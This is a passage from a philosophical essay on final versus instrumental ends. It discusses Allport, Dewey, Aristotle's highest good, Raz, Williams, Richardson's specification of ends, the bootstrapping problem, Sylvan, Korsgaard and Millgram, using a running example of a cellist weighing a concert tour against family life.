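Psychologists have also argued about whether a motive's origins matter. Sigmund Freud and William McDougall both traced adult motives back to a few basic instincts. McDougall, for example, thought a collector of bric-a-brac drew his enthusiasm from the parental instinct. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. He called any bond that remains "historical, not functional".

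His examples resemble Kate's. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea now that he is a rich banker. A musician practised because somebody had insulted his playing, and he now loves his instrument more than anything. A woman looks after an unwanted baby because she fears what the neighbours will say, and she comes to love the child so much that she stands by him when he grows up to be a criminal and the neighbours blame her for indulging him. None of them planned these attachments. On Schmidtz's model, we can acquire ends without choosing them, and these can still be rational in a sense if acquiring them served an end we had at the time.

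Allport's other evidence is much more mixed. Rats that learned a habit when they were hungry often repeated it when they were full. Rats whose ears had been irritated with a chemical were still cleaning them unusually often a month later, after the irritation had gone. Allport also cites stammers, phobias and workers who kept up a faster pace after their employer withdrew a bonus. These cases show that behaviour can outlast its purpose, but what remains may be a final end, a habit or a compulsion. A man with a phobia of trains, for example, isn't avoiding trains for the sake of avoiding trains. Similarly, the ex-sailor might have a final end because he longs for the sea, but not because he also wakes at four every morning for a watch he no longer has to keep.

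McDougall objected that if skills could turn into motives, we should be more and more strongly driven to do whatever we do best, such as walking and getting dressed. Allport accepted the point and amended his theory to say that a skill drives us only while we are still perfecting it. A learner is eager to drive, but an experienced driver just wants to get somewhere. Art, science and love can hold our interest for life because nobody perfects them. The amended theory fits the musician well, but it is less able to explain a man who enjoys his usual walk, and Allport concedes in a footnote that there are exceptions of this kind.

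Later accounts of the theory are more careful. A textbook outline from McGraw Hill calls functional autonomy Allport's "most distinctive and controversial" idea, and says that it covers only some motives. According to the outline, Allport came to distinguish two forms. *Perseverative* autonomy covers basic behaviour, such as an addiction, that continues without reinforcement. *Propriate* autonomy covers interests close to a person's sense of who they are. This distinction partly separates the stammer from the musician's love of his instrument.

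A more recent theory makes the difference between means and ends a matter of degree. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that people are intrinsically motivated to the extent that they see an activity and its goal as fused. They say fusion is helped when the activity and the goal have often occurred together, the activity is linked only to that goal, the two seem alike, and the goal is achieved soon after the activity. Woolley and Fishbach (2023), in *The Means–Ends Fusion Model of Intrinsic Motivation*, restate the theory with the same four conditions.

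This may explain well why birdwatching comes to feel like an end, but it doesn't quite explain what makes an end final. The bus driver feels calmer as soon as he reaches the marsh, and nothing else calms him in the same way. But if he goes only to feel calm, then calm is still his goal, however quickly he feels it. And Allport's sailor still longs for the sea long after he stopped earning his living there, so his end survives the loss of the goal it once served. Fusion could be one way people come to want a thing for its own sake, rather than what wanting it for its own sake consists in.

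### Dewey on revising means and ends together

The American philosopher John Dewey thought the division between means and ends was misleading. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that we can't judge an end properly without looking at what it takes to reach it and what it will lead to. He saw an end as a plan for dealing with a present difficulty, which we revise as we find out what the plan involves. Once we achieve the end, it becomes a condition of whatever we do next, and so a means. Dewey concluded that nothing is an end in itself, in the sense of having a value we can settle apart from its means and consequences.

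Dewey illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners touch the roasted pigs, lick their fingers and like the taste. From then on, people burn down houses whenever they want pork. He says there would be nothing absurd in this if ends had their value independently of the means to them.

A defender of the ordinary distinction can explain the absurdity more simply. The villagers also want somewhere to live, and a house is too much to give up for a dinner. They can still want the taste of pork for its own sake, just as the cellist still valued playing on mornings when it wasn't worth the sore wrists.

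Dewey's point about revision is harder to answer, because learning about the means can change *what* we want as well as how much we are willing to give up for it. At seventeen, Kate may have pictured surgery as a series of dramatic rescues. After years of training, she knows that it includes long clinics and patients who don't get better, and she may have come to care most about helping frightened people decide whether to have an operation. If so, she formed this end during her training, rather than fixing it first and then looking for ways to reach it.

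This counts against the idea, which Ngo also rejected, that each person has a permanent list of final ends. It doesn't show that final and instrumental ends can't be distinguished on a given day. This afternoon, Kate washes her hands to keep a wound clean, and she wouldn't bother if the wound would stay clean anyway. She also wants the patient to get well, and she would still want that even if it turned out to do nothing for her career.

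## What final ends do in an agent's reasoning and plans

Kate may want her patient to get well and, on the same afternoon, want to be home in time to see her sister, and neither end serves the other. Most people pursue several things for their own sakes and have to fit them all into one life. Aristotle seems to have thought that a single highest end makes this possible.

### From many stopping points to one

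If Aristotle's regress argument works, it shows that every chain of ends stops somewhere. It doesn't show that all the chains stop at the same place, though many readers think he inferred this. Suppose the cellist practises scales to win the audition, and wants to win it so that she can spend her days playing. She also buys compost to improve the soil, which she does for the sake of her garden. The first chain stops at playing and the second at the garden.

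The disputed sentence opens the second chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, breaks it down roughly like this:

1. There is an end that we want for its own sake, and for the sake of which we want everything else.
2. We don't choose everything for the sake of something else.
3. So the end in the first step is the best good.

Anscombe and several other philosophers thought Aristotle was using the second step to prove the first, which would be the mistake about the orchestra. His defenders reply that he only supposes the first step, but then it is hard to see why he mentions the second.

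Vranas, following a neglected paper by Michael Wedin, argues that Aristotle needs both steps. Suppose the cellist wanted everything, including her garden, for the sake of playing, and also wanted everything, including playing, for the sake of her garden. Two ends would then fit the description in the first step, so neither could be *the* best good. The second step rules this out. If she wants everything for the sake of playing, then playing is the only thing she could want for the sake of nothing else. So if she does want something for the sake of nothing else, it is playing, and she can't also want playing for the sake of the garden.

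This makes the inference valid, but the first step still has to be true. Vranas finds the beginnings of an argument for that step in Aristotle's remark that bridle-making serves horsemanship, horsemanship serves generalship, and political science directs them all. That may describe a well-run city, but nothing similar directs the cellist's playing and her gardening. Vranas also finds that Aristotle makes the smaller mistake of overlooking circular chains, like that of the man who works to eat and eats to work.

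Other defences make the conclusion more modest. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* proposes that each branching tree of ends has one end at the top, and that Aristotle allows for several trees, which is how the cellist's ends are arranged. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* reads Aristotle as arguing that rational agents do better to organise their lives around a final end, not that they must already have one. Whether the cellist would do better depends on what kind of end could organise both her playing and her garden.

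### One dominant end or an inclusive one

Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, argued that Aristotle had conflated two ideas of a highest end. A dominant end is one particular good that ranks above the rest, while an inclusive end is more like a plan for a whole life that includes everything the person values. Hardie took inclusive ends seriously because anyone can notice that pursuing one thing too eagerly puts other things at risk, and everyone who reflects in this way is, at least occasionally, planning a life.

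Ackrill's *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1980) defends an inclusive reading of Aristotle. On this reading, happiness consists of activities that are ends in themselves, and it is the most final end because it includes all the others, so there is nothing further to pursue it for. If this is right, the cellist's playing and her garden are final ends, and they are also constitutive ends because they are parts of a good life.

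The last book of the *Ethics* poses a problem for this reading. Judson (2009) reports in *John Lloyd Ackrill* that Ackrill agreed with many other commentators that Aristotle appears to say there that the best life is devoted as far as possible to contemplating eternal truths. This seems to make contemplation a dominant end.

In *Ends and Intrinsic Goods in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, Kraut (1987) argues that Aristotle had two dominant ends in mind, contemplation for the philosopher's life and political activity for the statesman's. Kraut objects to reading the end as a collection of goods, because Aristotle never gives an example of wanting something for the sake of a collection it belongs to, and belonging to one wouldn't explain why the thing is desirable. If a cellist asks why she should play, it doesn't help to tell her that playing is on a list that also includes gardening. A dominant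 end can explain more, and a person can also use it to decide how much of everything else to pursue. Kraut doesn't conclude that a philosopher should always contemplate as much as possible, since the good of other people sometimes requires the less desirable life.

Kraut is right about lists, but an inclusive end could be an arrangement, in which it matters how the parts fit together. The cellist's practice may be better for having friends who come to hear the results. A dominant end would give her clear priorities, but it would require her to garden for the sake of playing, which she doesn't do. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Happy Lives and the Human Good* describes a third possibility, which the book finds in Aristotle. A lower end might be worth choosing because it approximates the highest one, as acting well resembles contemplating well, without being a means to it or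 a part of it. The idea is ingenious, but it doesn't help the cellist, because weeding doesn't resemble playing Bach closely enough.

A highest end could also have a smaller role than it has in any of these accounts. Richardson (1992) argues that for Aristotle the ultimate end guides and regulates what we do without being the source of all other value, as the Stoics thought it was. The cellist's garden could then matter entirely for its own sake, while she uses some idea of how her life should go to decide when to stop weeding and practise. She could have final ends without any such idea, but she would still need some way to decide between them.

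### Nested goals and ground projects

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes people's smaller goals as nested inside larger ones. The cellist's goal of getting one phrase right is part of her goal of learning the sarabande, which is part of her life as a musician. The phrase matters to her mainly because of these larger goals, though she needn't think about them while she plays it. Raz holds that a person's well-being depends mostly on success in their most comprehensive goals, provided those goals are worthwhile.

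Many of these smaller goals are constitutive ends rather than means, and they need not all belong to one structure. Hearing the tapped rhythm, for example, may not be part of any larger goal.

Bernard Williams asked a different question, about what keeps a person going. Many of our desires depend on the assumption that we will be alive. The cellist wants her tooth fixed if she is going to be alive next week, but getting it fixed doesn't give her a reason to be alive then. Other desires do give her a reason to go on living, and Williams called the projects they belong to ground projects. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he says that people usually have a network of these projects rather than just one, and that a life would lose its meaning only if all or most of them failed. A ground project needn't be selfish, and a person may hardly notice having it until something threatens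 it.

A goal can contain many others without being a ground project. An accountant who would leave his job if he won the lottery has nested thirty years of smaller goals inside that job, but it doesn't give him a reason to go on living. Ground projects are closer to what Theunissen means by final ends. The cellist can't use either idea to decide what to do when two of her ground projects compete.

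### Deciding between music and family

Suppose the cellist now has an orchestra job and an eight-year-old son, and the orchestra asks her to play a concerto on a nine-week tour. She wants to play as well as she can, and she wants to be a good mother. Neither end is a means to the other, so she can't decide whether to go just by finding the best means. She also can't judge how much the tour matters until she knows whether playing as well as she can requires touring, so she can't yet decide by asking which end she wants more.

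Henry Richardson's method starts from this kind of uncertainty. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), argues that we can reason about an end by specifying it, or making it more concrete, before we act on it. To avoid doing this arbitrarily, we should choose the specification that gives the best fit among all our ends. Richardson applies the method even to ends we value solely for their own sake.

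The cellist begins by asking what each end involves. Thinking about her best months as a musician, she realises that what she valued most was working on hard music with people who listened closely to one another. The applause and travel mattered less than she had assumed. As for her son, she doesn't think a good mother has to be at home every evening. She wants him to be able to count on her in an ordinary week, and she wants to know what is going on in his life. She can then compare several ways of specifying the two ends together:

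| Playing well | Being a good mother | How they fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the best work anyone offers her | Seeing her son whenever she is free | Badly, because he could count on her only between tours |
| Practising alone at home | Being at home every evening | They don't conflict, but she loses what she valued most in playing |
| Working on hard music with others, and never being away for more than two weeks while he is at primary school | Being there in ordinary weeks and sharing some of the music with him | Well, and she has time for her friends and garden, but she can't do the whole tour |

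She chooses the third row. She offers to join the tour for its last two weeks and starts a quartet that rehearses at her house on Wednesdays. If the orchestra refuses, she stays at home.

Playing in the quartet is now one of her final ends. Although she arrived at it by reasoning from a more general end, she doesn't play in the quartet as a means to playing the cello. Sylvan makes the same point in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, with an example based on one of Richardson's. Someone wants to eat something light and vegetarian, sees that the only option is a salad, and thinks it would actually be very nice. They can then want the salad for its own sake.

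This kind of deliberation is ordinary. In the *Introduction* to *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Richardson notes that many couples have children without deliberating, but others think hard about whether to. Someone who worries about population growth and pollution may decide to have only one child. We could describe this as specifying the end of having a family so that it fits with another end. The wider an end's reach, the more often it needs specifying. The end of hearing a tapped rhythm never competes with the cellist's other ends for long enough to need it.

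One weakness of the method is that an agent can easily achieve good fit by cutting an end down. If the cellist decided that being a musician just means owning a cello, that end would fit with everything else in her life, but she would have given up the original end rather than specified it. To tell the difference, she has to judge what was worth wanting in the original end, and she can't judge that from fit alone. Richardson relies partly on trained perception, which makes a person aware of the ends at stake in a situation. The cellist might notice, for example, that her son goes quiet when she mentions the tour. This helps, but it means the method works best for people who already have good judgement.

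Some conflicts also can't be resolved by specifying the ends more precisely. If the orchestra told her to do the whole tour or resign, she could still deliberate well, but either way she would lose something she valued for its own sake. It would be dishonest to redescribe her ends afterwards so that nothing seemed to be missing.

Sylvan argues that specification can't be the only basic form of practical reasoning either. Wanting to reach the ending of a story, for instance, isn't a more specific way of wanting to enjoy the story. The cellist may also need to find someone to collect her son from school on Wednesdays, but doing so isn't a more specific way of playing in a quartet.

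### The bootstrapping problem

The cellist's decision to play in the quartet seems to give her a reason to arrange her Wednesdays accordingly. But this raises the objection Reath faced, that people could then justify any foolish plan just by adopting it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem.

White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, gives the example of deciding, for no good reason, to turn all the square tiles in a bathroom by 90 degrees. The floor will look and work as it did before. If the decision gave you reasons to take the means, you would have a reason to tear up the tiles, to turn them and to stick them down again. But doing those three things just is achieving the end, so by deciding to do something pointless, you would have given yourself a reason to do it.

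Perhaps intending an end does give us a reason, but a very weak one. White replies that even a weak reason would spoil deliberation. Before choosing between two ends, we need to compare the reasons for each, including the reasons for and against the means it would require. If intending an end added to those reasons, we couldn't finish the comparison without already knowing which end we were going to choose.

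Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees that ends don't create reasons in this way. A man who sets out to murder someone has no reason at all to buy poison. Raz thinks our reasons to take the means come from the value of what they help to bring about, whether or not it is one of our ends. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career, but she still has a reason to feed her two-year-old, and therefore a reason to buy food.

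Raz then has to explain what goes wrong when people don't take the means to their ends. A woman says she has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but has no intention of ever making one. She is irrational even if the car is a terrible buy. The philosopher John Broome suggested that rationality requires only that she either make an offer or give up the plan, so it doesn't follow that she ought to make an offer. Raz objects that making an offer would be one way of meeting this requirement, so she would still have a reason to make one, and by the same reasoning a murderer would have a reason to buy poison.

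Raz himself answers that her ability to act effectively has malfunctioned. If a murderer never gets round to buying the poison, the result is better than if he had, but he has still functioned badly as an agent. Raz adds that this kind of failure isn't limited to means. A person who dithers may fail to take the means to an end, or to adopt an end they can see they should adopt. He calls instrumental rationality a myth because he thinks we use the same abilities to reason about ends and about means.

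### Reasons to do one thing in order to do another

White raises a problem for the view that only the value of an end matters. Suppose you have time this afternoon either to visit your friend Gilly, who lives to the north, or to see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are worth doing, and you choose the exhibition. Visiting Gilly would still be good, and you would have to walk north to do it, but you surely have no reason to walk north and then turn back.

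Raz can avoid this result by saying that we have a reason to take a step in a plan only if we are pursuing the plan. He admits the exact condition is hard to state, and Annabel's case shows why, since she has a reason to buy food even though she isn't pursuing any plan to feed her child.

White solves this by changing what the reason is for. If you have a reason to do something, and you can do it only by taking a certain step, you have a reason to take that step *in order to* do it. For example, you have a reason to walk north in order to visit Gilly, but no reason simply to walk north. White compares this with having a meeting at nine. You have a reason to arrive a few minutes before nine, which is also before noon, but arriving at eleven isn't doing what you have reason to do.

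The three ways of thinking about reasons give different answers to the same questions:

| Is there a reason to... | If having an end gives the reason | If only the end's value matters | On White's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tear up the tiles, having decided to turn them? | Yes | No | No |
| walk north, having chosen the exhibition? | No | Yes | Only in order to visit Gilly |
| buy food, for Annabel? | No | Yes | Yes, in order to feed her child |

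White's account gives the most plausible answer in each row, but it can seem to make reasons depend too much on motives. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a dying patient in great pain who wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. A doctor might give him the drug out of revenge, yet his pain seems to be a reason to give it whatever the doctor is thinking. White replies that the doctor has a reason to give the drug in order to relieve the pain, whatever she intends, and that if she does what she has reason to do, the patient will get the drug. This reply is reasonable, but it is more natural to say that the vengeful doctor did the right thing for the wrong reason.

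Adopting an end still makes a difference. Raz thinks a worthwhile goal brings into play reasons that apply only to people who have it. Buying a rare stamp usually has no point for someone who doesn't collect stamps. If a man is trying to run a marathon every day in August, running one on the twentieth is crucial to him, but for anyone else it would only be a chance to find out what a marathon feels like. Likewise, the cellist's decision to play in the quartet gives her a reason to learn the cello part of a particular piece by Wednesday, because the quartet is worth playing in *and* she has chosen it.

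Having something as a final end may not be enough to give a person reasons to pursue it. On the simple view, turning the tiles could be a final end, and a person could spend years treating it as a source of reasons. If Raz and White are right, those reasons would still be imaginary. On Theunissen's account, having a final end partly consists in being disposed to treat it as giving reasons, but whether it really gives any depends on whether it is worth pursuing.

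### Acting for the sake of something

Sylvan denies that fitting means to ends is a basic requirement of rationality, though most philosophers who write about rationality think it is. When a person builds a toy house from blocks for fun, laying each block is part of building the house rather than a means to it. Buying the blocks happens before the building starts, so Sylvan calls it a precondition. Sylvan thinks that once we separate parts from preconditions, we find very few ordinary actions that people do purely as means.

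Sylvan also thinks something is wrong with treating our own actions as means. Forks and paintbrushes are means, but a person who thought of her own movements as tools for producing a result would feel like a puppeteer. Eating each bite of a sandwich in order to have finished it is different from enjoying each bite as part of the sandwich. Sylvan replaces means and ends with the broader idea of acting *for the sake of* something, which can be a person, a value such as equality, or a result. On this view, the basic order in a rational person's mind runs from the values she holds dear to the activities she takes up for their sake, and then to the parts and preconditions of those activities.

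This describes the cellist at her best, when she plays the sarabande and each bar shares in the value of the whole piece. It is less convincing about her scales, or about a worker who stands on a production line all day to feed his children. Sylvan says that people who work merely for incentives aren't fully rational. But this worker seems fully rational, and if he is alienated, the fault is more likely in the job. Sylvan could reply that the worker does it for his children's sake. That is true, but he still feeds them by earning money, and he would be irrational if he wanted to feed them and never turned up to work.

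The woman who won't make an offer for the car shows how much of the ordinary idea survives. Making an offer is part of buying a car, so Sylvan can say that she is refusing to do part of what she intends. If she also had to sell her old car first and refused, Sylvan would say that she was refusing a precondition. In both cases, her mistake is to keep the end while rejecting something it requires, which is very close to what other philosophers mean by failing to take the means. Sylvan's stronger point is that "in order to" explanations aren't enough on their own. If the cellist could only say what each of her actions would produce, and never name anything she acted for the sake of, she would have no sense of why any of it mattered.

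### Whether an agent needs lasting ends

A creature that never thought beyond the next few minutes could still act. Raz points out that in the simplest cases, having an end is just intending to do something now or soon, such as drinking from the glass on the desk. Many animals have no grasp of the distant future and can't reason about alternative ends, but they set out to get things, fail and try again. Frankfurt's wanton, which acts on whichever desire is strongest, would also be an agent in this sense. So something can apparently be an agent even if all its ends are local.

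It is harder to imagine an agent with only instrumental ends. A courier might do everything on his employer's instructions, so that each delivery serves one of his employer's ends. But we could still ask why he follows the instructions. He may want the money for something, or be loyal to his employer, or simply like driving. If he had no reason of this kind, he would have no ends of his own.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that an action has to come from the agent as a whole, not just from a desire or some other force inside her. She compares a person with a city. A city can act only through a constitution that settles who decides and how, so when a few citizens attack their neighbours, the city hasn't gone to war. In the same way, a person needs principles for deciding which of her desires to act on. Someone who followed each impulse, with no principle connecting one case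 to the next, would be only a heap of impulses, with no agent there to act. Korsgaard concludes that we have to unify ourselves to act at all, and that we can do this well or badly.

This is a good description of what the cellist does when she decides about the tour. She can't just wait to see whether her ambition or her love for her son is stronger. But the argument doesn't show that she needs lasting ends. A man who hums at the sink because he feels like it, and would stop if the phone rang, is acting on a modest principle about when to hum. He could be unified enough to act even if none of his ends lasted more than a few minutes.

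Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, rejects measuring real agents against any ideal of agency, including Korsgaard's. He starts from determination, his term for an agent's ability to stay on course. If you kick a ball across a car park towards your car, a gust of wind may blow it away, but if you walk, you get there by allowing for the wind and going round the children playing in the way. Agents also have to cope with reasons to change course. A friend of Millgram's has decided to keep some free time each week for the sake of her sanity, but there is a good argument for doing every task on her list now. Resisting those arguments is part of her agency.

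Millgram borrows from research on bounded rationality, which studies how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions. They use rules of thumb, such as taking the first option that is good enough, and every such rule works better in some situations than in others. Millgram argues that the same is true of ways of being an agent:

| What drives the agent | Where it works | Where it breaks down |
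| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | Where the goals still matter | A social climber whose only goal is to rise among the nobility is lost after a revolution abolishes it |
| Plans | Where other people and institutions are predictable | In a failed state, or for someone so poor that any small expense ruins the plan |
| Feedback about how things are going | Where old goals have stopped mattering and the agent needs new ones | When a drug acts directly on the feedback, the agent may become an addict |

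Millgram concludes that we have no clear idea of an agent, even an ideal one, that could change its design without limit as circumstances changed and still stay on course. An agent stays on course because it has a stake in doing so, and that stake depends on how the agent works. Millgram's example is the hero of Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, who fits in wherever he goes. Zelig would have to conform out of fear in a hostile society and out of idealism on a newly founded kibbutz, so it is unclear in what sense he would be pursuing the same thing in both places.

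This is a strong argument against an ideal agent that succeeds everywhere, but Korsgaard's ideal is an agent whose actions are really its own, and such an agent could still fail in a revolution or a famine. Millgram's table does count against the idea that all agents need the same kind of unity. A person guided by feedback may have no fixed principles about what to pursue and still keep her life going for decades.

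Millgram also thinks someone can stay on course without pursuing a goal. His example is a politician who serves his constituents for years by constantly changing his goals and even his principles. Millgram says serving them isn't itself a goal, because it is never finished and the politician keeps revising his idea of what it involves. But playing the cello is never finished either, and it can still be a final end, so the politician may have had one final end all along.

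Suppose the cellist injures her hand and it never heals. If every reason she had depended on playing, she wouldn't know what to do the next morning. More probably, a neighbour's daughter asks for lessons, the cellist enjoys the first one, and she agrees to another. For some months she might have no long-range end, only a series of afternoons that go well or badly. Korsgaard would want to know what principle connects the afternoons. Millgram would think it enough that she kept going, and teaching might later become an end she could plan around.
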